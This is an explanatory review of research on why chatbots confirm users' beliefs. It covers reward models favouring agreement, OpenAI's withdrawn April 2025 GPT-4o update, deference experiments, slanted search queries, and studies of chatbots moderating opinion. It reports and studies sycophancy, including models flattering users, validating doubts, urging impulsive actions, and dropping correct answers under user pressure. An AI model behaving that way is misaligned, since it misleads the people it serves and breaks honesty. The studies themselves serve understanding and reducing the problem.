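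Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's own. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then sampled several replies from another model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest.

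For most factual questions, these reward models favoured the correction. That makes sense if raters like both agreement and accuracy, because an answer that endorses a mistake is agreeable but inaccurate. The experiment was limited to small reward models, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The researchers also produced the two kinds of reply by giving the model different instructions, so the scores may partly reflect differences in tone.

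Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the simple example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the gap and leave the model agreeing as often as it did before training. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a claim only by what it emphasises or leaves out.

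Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters favour agreement because they want to be kind to the user, and others because they prefer answers that match their own beliefs. They conjecture that in the second case the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that changes in the raters' own state could also shift their ratings, and that these shifts could enter the reward model in the same way.

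### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users who click a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to be the most biased. In April 2025 OpenAI added ratings from such buttons to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the updated model within days. The company explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

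OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

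In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted the model's default personality and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, it wrote that the update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI had also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

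Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A company that chooses between versions by how much users like them could end up with a more agreeable model even without training on thumbs data.

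The episode is good evidence that a change in training can quickly make a widely used model much more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings were the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also supports only a narrow version of the approval view, in which the effect depends on whose approval a developer uses and how much weight it gets. By OpenAI's account, one reward signal had restrained sycophancy and another had encouraged it.

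### The same model with different training data

A cleaner test is to start from one model and change only the training data. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, did this with a deliberately trivial measure of deference. In their test conversations, the user and the assistant take turns assigning values to the same items. The user might say that x is 12 and the assistant that x is 47. The model then has to give the value of x. There is no right answer, and the researchers balanced who spoke last. The score is

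(answers matching the user − answers matching the assistant) / (sum of the two),

so a model that always follows the user scores +1 and one that always follows its own earlier statements scores −1.

Among 26 commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored highest, at nearly +0.8, meaning they followed the user about nine times in ten. The newer GPT-5 and Claude 4 models showed little or no bias. Pan and colleagues then further trained two small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families. DPO on either of two preference datasets made both models defer more to the user. Supervised fine-tuning on any of three datasets of step-by-step reasoning, written by models or people, made both defer less.

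One of the preference datasets was hh-rlhf, in which Sharma and colleagues had found that raters' choices favoured agreement. Training on those choices increased deference. The other dataset, UltraFeedback, contains judgements by GPT-4. Training on a model's judgements can evidently increase deference too, perhaps because the model learned its own standards partly from human ratings.

The result fits broader comparisons. For example, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that capitulation is largely absent from base models. But deferring to a user about the value of x is very different from endorsing their politics. A dataset that other researchers designed to reduce sycophancy barely changed the score, which suggests that the test at least partly measures something else. Less deference isn't always an improvement. Pan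 and colleagues suspect that reasoning traces teach a model to rely on its own earlier text, and such a model may also ignore a user who is right.

### What users reward

Most of this evidence comes from paid raters or reward models, but in two experiments from 2026, people talked to a chatbot themselves. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions. One put accuracy first and held its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, two were sycophantic (one mildly, one strongly), and the last had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral general-knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version finished with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the version with no special instructions and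 9 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with a randomly assigned version. On a five-point scale, people rated the accurate version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic version 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. An earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, on personal conflicts, also found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic answers.

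However, people did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini, which already sided with the user in 72 to 80 per cent of answers on question sets from Perez and colleagues. If ratings level off around there, developers seeking users' approval would have little reason to make such a model more sycophantic, but they would still get lower ratings for making it more accurate under pressure.

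People changed their opinions in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no detectable difference between the versions. Their confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the accurate version and 4 per cent with the ordinary one, though this difference became less certain once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

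Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people disliked disagreement itself or just the way the accurate version expressed it. They had told that version to be respectful, but participants found it less respectful than the others. They also measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so no participant knowingly chose a pleasant falsehood over the truth.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026, in Korean) describes a similar experiment that the psychologists Braeden Hall and William Hart ran with 438 people. Participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. Those who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer, more developed replies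 and felt they had learned more.

The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. The approval view predicts this, since developers train chatbots partly on what people like, but the experiment did not examine the chatbot's training, so it cannot show that ratings caused the chatbot to behave this way. Hall and Hart also studied a single conversation on a single kind of problem and did not measure whether anyone later made a better decision.

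### Whether raters reward agreement only when they cannot check

Even if nearly all of this is true, raters may want correct answers and reward agreement only when they can't tell whether an answer is correct. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions mostly chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably on hard questions that they weren't allowed to look up, which supports this idea. If this is right, better checking would solve the problem. Developers could give raters search tools, hire experts, or use programs that verify answers in mathematics and coding.

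This is plausible for factual questions, though the regression by Sharma and colleagues is some evidence against it, because raters still tended to prefer the reply that agreed with the user when GPT-4 judged both replies equally truthful. Raters also have to want to check a claim, and users who already believe a false one have little reason to look it up before pressing thumbs-up. Giving search tools to half of a group of raters would show how much of their preference for agreement comes from ignorance.

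Better checking would help much less with opinions and personal decisions. A rater cannot look up whether a four-day week is desirable, or whether somebody should call their former partner. Raters may mark an answer down for endorsing a mistake about arthritis, but they usually cannot mark one down as wrong for endorsing a user's politics, so no penalty for error offsets any reward for agreement. Participants in the experiments by Naveed and Fain and by Hall and Hart discussed questions of this kind.

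Who does the rating matters more for opinions. Suppose raters prefer their own views, are evenly divided on an issue, and judge answers to other people's questions. Half will reward agreement with the user and half will reward disagreement, so the two cancel out. They don't cancel when users rate answers to their own questions, because each user rewards agreement with themselves. ChatGPT users were rating answers to their own questions when they pressed the thumbs-up button, and so were the crowdworkers whose choices make up hh-rlhf.

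Developers could therefore reduce this kind of bias by having independent people do the rating, provided those people are not just being kind to the user. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to go further and replace human ratings with explicit rules or supervision by other models. The UltraFeedback result suggests that supervision by other models can have the same problem, because training on GPT-4's judgements also made models defer more to the user.

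## The view that users get confirmation because of how they ask

On this view, a chatbot can confirm what people believe even if it has no tendency to please them. People's beliefs shape the questions they ask, and a chatbot that answers those questions as asked will return material that fits the beliefs. For example, someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful asks about its risks, while someone who thinks coffee is healthy asks about its benefits. Each gets a list that may be accurate but leaves out the evidence on the other side.

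This view comes from research on search engines. Leung and Urminsky point out that people can see different results even when an engine treats everyone alike, because they type different things. Critics had mostly worried about "filter bubbles", in which an engine learns each person's tastes and adjusts the results to match. For differences in wording to reinforce people's views, their beliefs have to influence how they word a question, the wording has to change the answer, and the answer has to affect what they believe afterwards. These effects multiply, so if any one of them is small, the overall effect is small too.

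### From beliefs to search terms

Leung and Urminsky ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants and preregistered 14 of them. In one, they asked 768 people what they believed about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each search term on a seven-point scale, for example from health risks to health benefits. Most terms were neutral, and the share that leaned either way ranged from 9 per cent on crime to 34 per cent on the economic effects of coronavirus.

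People's beliefs predicted the direction of their search terms on all six topics, but only weakly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Squaring these correlations shows that beliefs accounted for about 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in search terms.

The link between belief and search term was stronger when people looked into something that concerned them. Another 713 participants each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8 per cent said they had chosen their term to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out barely changed the result. This fits Klayman and Ha's account of positive testing. However, people may not know their own motives, or may not want to admit them.

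Real searches show a similar pattern. Between the 2020 American presidential election and the inauguration, people in states with a higher Republican vote were more likely to search for "Trump won" than "Biden won" (a correlation of 0.53 across the states and the capital). This correlation compares states, and correlations between averages are often much higher than correlations between individuals. Leung and Urminsky also found that 26 per cent of the 73 most common Google searches about caffeine leaned one way.

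### From search terms to beliefs

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search affects beliefs by randomly assigning 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Because the terms were assigned at random, they did not depend on what people already thought. Afterwards, beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term on every topic. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations (d), beside the results for the terms people wrote themselves.

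| Topic | Self-written terms that leaned | Correlation of belief and term | Effect of opposite searches (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Some of these effects are very large for a single search. To test whether the assigned term itself had hinted at the answer they wanted, the researchers gave 251 people different caffeine terms but showed everyone the same balanced results. They found no difference in beliefs, which suggests that the content of the results caused the effects.

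The search results also affected which drink people chose. Leung and Urminsky had 346 Dutch undergraduates search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then choose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52 per cent took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36 per cent of those who had read about risks.

Leung and Urminsky repeated the experiment with answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They showed 774 people its response to one of two opposite queries about caffeine, gas prices, crime or nuclear energy. Beliefs again followed the query on all four topics, by about half a standard deviation each for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the responses included a sentence or two acknowledging the opposing view. An answer about the benefits of caffeine, for example, ended with a warning about insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The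 effect was much smaller than with Google for nuclear energy (0.50 against 1.39), but larger for crime.

These experiments compare opposite queries, but most people write neutral ones. Leung and Urminsky's study is a better guide to ordinary use because it followed people from their initial beliefs through their searches to their final beliefs. They had 751 people rate their beliefs about caffeine and write a search term. Some then searched with their own term, and the others searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of initial belief was associated with 0.64 extra points of final belief among those who used their own term, compared with 0.55 among those who used the balanced term. The difference was statistically significant, but even after a balanced search, people's final beliefs depended heavily on their initial ones.

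The direction of the search terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64. Suppose two people start four points apart on the seven-point scale. After searching with their own terms, they will on average be about 2.6 points apart, and the difference in direction between their search terms will account for 0.18 points of that gap. Some of the drop from four points is probably noise, since people who give an extreme rating once often give a milder one the next time. In this study, narrow queries slightly reduced how far people moved together, rather than driving them further apart.

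In another caffeine study, Leung and Urminsky had 333 people write their own search terms, but showed some of them results for a different term. People who saw results for their own terms ended up about as negative about caffeine as those who saw results for "caffeine health risks", and more negative than those who saw results for a balanced term. If people of all opinions tend to ask about dangers, their searches push them in the same direction, and this slant comes from the users rather than the system.

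### Correcting for a narrow question

Searching again does not necessarily correct for how people first phrased their question. In a small study with 130 participants, a second search did not weaken the link between initial and final beliefs. Asking people to think about the opposite query worked better. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked some of them beforehand how their beliefs might differ had they used the other term. This cut the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. That is a substantial effect for one question, but about half the gap remained, and the method requires someone to prompt the user.

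A system can also broaden its answers without any effort from the user. Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots on ChatGPT for a study about age and mental ability. They instructed one to give the most relevant and accurate answer and the other to give a balanced answer with several perspectives, and they limited both to about 250 words. Each of the 793 participants asked one of the chatbots a question of their own. Afterward, those who used the balanced chatbot held more positive beliefs about mental ability in old age, by 0.58 points on average, and they found its answers no less useful or relevant. Studies with a modified search engine gave similar results.

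Broader answers therefore changed beliefs without annoying anyone. However, these studies measured the average belief after the search, and a higher average doesn't show that people relied less on their earlier beliefs. The average would also rise if most people had asked about decline and the balanced chatbot told them about wisdom and experience as well. To show that broad answers reduce reinforcement, researchers would need to measure beliefs beforehand and check that people on both sides moved towards each other.

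Some products already broaden users' questions. When Leung and Urminsky tried Microsoft's Bing with GPT-4, it turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy. It did not do this consistently, and in a further experiment, opposite queries about caffeine still led people to different beliefs.

Broad answers have drawbacks, too. Someone who wants the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower does not need its height, and on a topic full of misinformation a broader answer may expose some people to falsehoods they would otherwise have missed. Leung and Urminsky expect broad answers to have less effect on people with strong political convictions. They used caffeine in so many studies partly because people's beliefs about it are easy to change.

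### Searching by conversation

People write differently to a chatbot than to a search engine, which could make their questions narrower. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested this in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, when chatbots connected to search were still new. (This is Nikhil Sharma, not the Sharma who analysed Anthropic's ratings.) They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt cancellation, and then write a short essay. Participants used either a conventional search engine or one of two chatbots built on GPT-4, one with links to its sources and one without. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic, chosen to balance the two sides, and the researchers instructed the chatbots to stay neutral.

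For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that went against the person's view from the percentage that fitted it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15 with the plain chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that gave links. People made about three and a half queries each, so a 15-point difference means roughly one extra confirming query for every two people. Part of the increase may come from people writing longer queries to chatbots, since a full question may reveal a lean that a few keywords from the same person often would not. This makes little difference to the view that users get confirmation because of how they ask, because a system can respond only to what the person types.

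The extra confirming queries had mixed effects. People's attitudes did not change noticeably with any of the systems, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. After the search, participants also rated their agreement with two new articles, one that shared their view and one that did not. Here the groups differed. The gap between the two ratings was 0.8 points on a five-point scale for people who had used the search engine and about 1.8 for those who had used a chatbot. The researchers had not measured this gap before the search, so they relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

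In a second experiment, with 213 people, Nikhil Sharma and colleagues had participants use a chatbot that shared their view, opposed it or was neutral. The chatbot that shared people's views made their queries even more one-sided. Narrow questions and sycophancy can therefore reinforce each other, because an agreeable answer prompts a narrower question, which even a system with no tendency to agree would answer narrowly.

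### How far wording moves a model

These experiments all study people. Other experiments vary the prompt and measure only the model's answer, which makes it possible to test the effect of what the user believes separately from the effect of what the user asks.

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, ten times each. In a typical prompt, the user said they believed abortion was totally justified, then asked either whether it was totally justified or whether it was totally unjustified. The model had to answer yes or no and briefly explain. In other prompts, the user stated the opposite belief before the same questions, so a model that ignored the user's belief would agree with it half the time. In a further set, the user also asked the model to focus on reasons that either supported or challenged their view.

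| Topic | Followed the request to support or challenge | Sided with the stated belief (no request) | Sided against it | Took no side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Revolution | 84% | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Freedom of speech | 81% | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Abortion | 79% | 51% | 40% | 10% |
| World War II | 77% | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Angles of a triangle | 75% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Greatest philosopher | 75% | 53% | 47% | 0% |
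| Gravity | 68% | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| LGBT rights | 63% | 56% | 39% | 5% |
| DNA | 63% | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Climate change | 63% | 54% | 46% | 0% |

Adas and colleagues found that stating a belief made little difference. Models showed a statistically significant lean towards the user on four topics, which were World War II, LGBT rights, freedom of speech and climate change. The share of answers siding with the user ranged from 47 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 57 per cent for Qwen 2.5. An explicit request had a much greater effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it in 59 per cent of answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84 per cent. Letting models reason for longer changed almost nothing.

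A model's own slant can be much larger than its deference to the user. The models agreed every time when the user believed that humans are the main cause of climate change, and 8 per cent of the time when the user denied it. Believers and sceptics therefore usually got the same verdict, and the user's belief shifted the answer by only 8 percentage points. On freedom of speech, the models agreed with 99 per cent of the statements that it should not be forbidden and 18 per cent of the statements that it should.

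Small differences in these data mean little. When the user correctly believed that DNA carries genetic information, 9 per cent of answers counted as contradicting them, presumably because "yes" and "no" are easy to confuse when a question contains "not". The measure also counts an answer that takes no side as a failure to agree. On abortion, the models sided with the user in 56 per cent of the answers that took a side, which is as high as on most topics where the lean was significant. Because every prompt required a yes or a no, the low rates in the last column are weak evidence of how often chatbots give both sides in normal use.

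A question can also steer a model when the user states no belief. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) took cases from law, medicine and finance and changed the wording of the question while keeping the facts fixed. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the correct category is courts. The researchers could ask a neutral question about which category applied, or ask whether it was courts or whether it was consumer issues. On multiple-choice versions, nine open models answered 55 to 62 per cent of neutral questions correctly. Naming the right option raised accuracy to between 70 and 90 per cent. Naming a wrong one generally lowered it, though two models did slightly better than on the neutral question.

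Where the slant appeared also mattered. Kim and colleagues kept the question neutral but added a premise that favoured a wrong option, such as the customer's annoyance with the shop. Accuracy was 67 to 85 per cent, compared with 28 to 61 per cent when the question itself named the wrong option. Combining the premise with a slanted question gave about the same accuracy as the slanted question alone. Accuracy on the neutral question was higher with the misleading premise than without it, perhaps because the premise drew attention to useful facts, so the comparison isn't entirely clean.

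These prompts don't state a user's opinion, so the models have none to flatter unless they infer one from the question itself. Relevance doesn't excuse the errors either, because whether the case is about courts depends on the facts. The models appear to treat an option named in the question as a clue to the answer. Larger models in the same family were less affected by misleading questions, and all nine models are small or old by current standards.

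When users offer an opinion, its phrasing matters. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions. They asked each question alone, then with a correct suggestion and an incorrect one, in 21 phrasings. Averaged over topics, a wrong suggestion made the models abandon about 20 per cent of the answers they had got right without help. A correct suggestion fixed 53 per cent of the answers they had got wrong, but it also turned 4.5 per cent of right answers into wrong ones, which gives some idea of how often answers change for no good reason.

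Confident suggestions had more influence than hesitant ones, but it hardly mattered whether users called themselves experts. The most influential phrasing presented the opinion as one the user and the model shared, then asked what "we" think the answer is. With a wrong suggestion, this cut accuracy from 57 per cent to 28. The next most influential phrasing attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points. But someone who has just been told what "we" think could correctly answer "What do we think the answer is?" by repeating it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this phrasing may change the task, and suggest testing an opinion that the user shares with a third party instead.

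Dubois and colleagues (2026), in *Ask don't tell*, compared questions with statements that had the same content. Models were more sycophantic in response to statements, particularly when the user expressed strong conviction or wrote in the first person. Telling the model to turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

A user who writes "I'm sure coffee is bad for my heart" could instead ask "Is coffee bad for the heart?" This leaves out the user's conviction, so a correction would no longer contradict the user. But the question is still narrow, because it names only harm to the heart. "How does coffee affect the heart?" would remove that slant as well. The experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that this second change matters, since their slanted prompts were already questions.

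Not every bias in a message passes into the answer. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether a user who reasons badly makes a model reason badly too. They chose nine biases, including confirmation bias and the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long things take). They then paired a message displaying each bias with decision problems designed to elicit each of the nine from the model, which made 81 combinations and 24,300 prompts. The important feature of the design is a control in which the user sends a neutral message first. It splits the total effect of a biased message in two:

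total effect = effect of any message + effect of its biased content.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average bias score was 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Adding a message raised the score by 0.086, and making its content biased lowered it by 0.035, so the overall rise from 0.350 to 0.401 came from the presence of a message and not from the user's bias. Biased content significantly lowered the score in five of the eight models and raised it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. There was no sign that a user's bias brought out the same bias in the model, and the model's own confirmation bias hardly changed with the content of the message.

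Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an obvious display of bias triggers a resistance that models acquired in training. Their messages were obvious, since the researchers used only those in which a panel of other models could identify the bias. The narrow queries that Leung and Urminsky collected are much subtler. Weerasekara and colleagues also measured reasoning errors, and a model can agree with a user's opinion without making one.

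### Telling relevance from sycophancy

Someone who asks for the risks of caffeine and gets a list of risks has received a relevant answer. The answer isn't sycophantic, because a coffee lover who typed the same words should get the same list. But relevance and sycophancy are hard to tell apart in records of real conversations, because people who dislike coffee are more likely to ask about its risks.

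A simple model shows what an experiment has to vary. Let u be the user's view and q the direction of the question, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that

lean of the answer = s + a × q + b × u.

Here s is the system's slant, a is how strongly it responds to the question, and b is how strongly it defers to the user's view. If views and questions have a correlation of r, then a user with view u will on average ask a question of direction r × u. Substituting this for q gives

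average lean = s + (a × r + b) × u.

Comparing the answers that supporters and opponents ordinarily receive measures a × r + b, where a is how strongly answers follow a question's wording, r is the correlation between users' views and their wording, and b is how strongly answers follow users' views when the wording is the same. If a were 0.5 and r were 0.34, the correlation Leung and Urminsky found for foods, answers would follow users' views with a strength of 0.17 even if b were zero. An observer could easily report this as sycophancy. If r were 0.13, the strength would be 0.065. Because r is small, even a system that responds strongly to wording produces only modest reinforcement this way.

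The usual test for sycophancy measures b, because it varies only the user's stated belief. Adas and colleagues used it, and experiments that tell a model the user's politics work similarly. To measure a, researchers must change the question and leave out the user's belief, as Leung and Urminsky did in their ChatGPT study and Kim and colleagues did with neutral and slanted questions. When the belief comes in a separate message, researchers also need a neutral message as a control, or they will count the effect of having a conversation at all as deference.

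Even when the question stays the same, a model may have good reason to change its answer, because a user's opinion can be evidence. If a user says that an expert gave a certain answer, a model that has low confidence in its own answer has some reason to adopt the expert's. Seo and colleagues address this by including correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, and by recording what the model answered without a suggestion. Adopting a suggestion may be reasonable when the model could not answer the question alone, but abandoning a correct and well-supported answer is hard to defend.

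When a user asks for one side of an argument, a model can supply the reasons without changing its conclusion, so experiments should score the two separately. When users correctly said that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and asked for reasons to doubt it, the models answered "no" to the question of whether they do in at least 78 per cent of cases. Some justified this by explaining that the angles of a triangle on a sphere add up to more, which is true and a good reply to the request. The "no" is less defensible, since the question was about triangles in the ordinary sense.

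The distinction is also less clear when a question assumes something false or disputed. A list of reasons is a relevant answer to "Why is nuclear power too dangerous to use?", but a knowledgeable friend would probably add that many experts reject the premise. A model that omits this may be answering narrowly or avoiding disagreement. One way to tell is to ask the same question as a user who says they support nuclear power and want to understand the other side. The model was deferring to the first user if it now challenges the premise, and just answering the question if it gives the same list.

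Narrow questions cannot explain every kind of agreement. A model may abandon a correct multiplication when the user objects, or praise a poem when the user asked only for feedback, though neither user asked a one-sided question. Where people do seek information, however, the view has a practical consequence that the other explanations lack. On this view, even if developers removed all deference, so that b was zero, people would still get somewhat different answers depending on what they already believed.

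## The view that models pull users towards mainstream opinion

A fourth view is that chatbots reinforce what people believe only slightly, if at all, whereas the three explanations above all assume that they do. Developers train their models on much the same text and sell them as accurate, so people with different beliefs get similar answers, and those answers stay close to expert opinion. Almost any chatbot will contradict someone who thinks vaccines cause autism. In the formula lean = s + a × q + b × u, this view holds that the system's slant, s, matters much more than its response to the user's wording or views, and that the slant is towards the mainstream.

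### Why models might favour experts

In his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that language models pull users towards mainstream opinion. His central claim, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), is that social media moved power away from experts and towards the public's "beliefs, biases and preferred communication styles", whereas language models are "a technocratising force" that moves influence back. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to this essay. Hvylya reports that Williams compares the models to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts scientifically and explain them to citizens.

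Part of the argument is commercial. AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level answers to everyone, and partisan or false answers make the product worse and may damage a company's reputation or get it sued. Social media platforms, by contrast, earn money from attention, which an outrageous post can attract whether or not it is true. Williams also thinks chatbots may be better than human experts at persuading people, because they can use encyclopaedic knowledge to address a person's particular doubts, don't tire of questions, and are polite where experts can be condescending.

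In *Pro-social media*, Matthews compares chatbots to American network television from the time when three national broadcasters competed for the same audience. At dinner time in the mid-1960s, nine in ten televisions in use were showing one of their newscasts. Matthews calls such media "converging" because they give people a shared picture of events. Matthews argues that chatbots should have a similar effect because they learn from similar text and behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context.

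Matthews's main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives on the site. Matthews reports that chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers.

Television also shows that a shared view of the world can be narrow. In 1961 CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the civil rights activists who challenged segregation on buses in the South. Models that pull users towards expert opinion make them better informed only where the experts are right.

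The commercial argument may not hold for long. Brady and Finkel point out in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that when advertisers pay for a free product, the company makes its money by capturing attention. Even paying customers may not reward accuracy. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people were less satisfied with the most accurate chatbot than with any of the others.

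The effect on public opinion also depends on how many people ask chatbots about politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news regardless of AI. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) includes a survey of 2,499 British adults taken just after the July 2024 general election. Only 9 per cent had used a chatbot for political information in the previous four weeks, while 54 per cent had used television. Chatbots have many more users now, so their share is probably higher.

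### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

Burn-Murdoch tested this view directly in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the *Financial Times* on 28 March 2026. The test used tens of thousands of answers from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political opinions. Language models played users who discussed these opinions with popular chatbots. Half of these simulated users had instructions about what to believe, based on survey answers, and half did not.

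Every chatbot nudged users away from the most extreme positions. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, which moved most users to the right but conservative hardliners towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them about as strongly towards the centre-left. When the chatbots knew a user's politics, they still steered hardliners on both sides away from the extremes on average. They also almost never agreed with conspiracy claims about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

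The chatbots do not all have the same slant, so someone who chose Grok because it suited their politics would get different answers than someone who chose ChatGPT. But Burn-Murdoch reports that the moderating effect remained after accounting for which party's supporters use which chatbot.

James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, attacked the method in UnHerd (2026). By Rosen-Birch's account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's opinion after the conversation as a weighted average,

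new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer,

and justified the weights by citing a study in *Science* about persuasion by AI. Rosen-Birch objects that the study tested models with instructions to persuade people. It does not show that people generally move 20 per cent of the way towards whatever a chatbot says.

This objection undermines any estimate of how far people would move. The direction does not depend on the 20 per cent, because any average of the user's opinion and the chatbot's falls between them. But for the same reason, the formula counts almost any answer milder than the user's view as moderating. Suppose one user stands at +0.9 on nuclear power and another at −0.9, and a chatbot that knows their views answers +0.5 to the supporter and −0.5 to the opponent. The chatbot has sided with both users, but the formula moves them to +0.82 and −0.82, so they appear less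 extreme.

A real supporter who heard a chatbot agree with them might not move at all, or might become more confident. The formula rules this out in advance, so the result for chatbots that knew the user's politics shows only that their answers were usually less extreme than hardliners' opinions, not that they avoided reinforcement. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which is unfair because the article reports that result to address it.

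Language models may also be poor stand-ins for voters. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had 18 models predict people's answers to the same survey. The models did poorly on subgroups, and their predictions depended heavily on the prompt's wording. This is less of a problem for the simulated users who were given beliefs from the survey, but even they may not respond to an argument as a person would, so their responses cannot show that any real person changed their mind.

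### Conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide better evidence, because they measure what people believe before and after talking to a model. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A model summarized the belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the belief, using evidence that addressed their reasons. A control group talked to the model about something else. In the study's two experiments, belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations relative to the control group. These effects are very large for a correction, and they had barely faded two months later.

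In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,290 Americans to find out why it worked, changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
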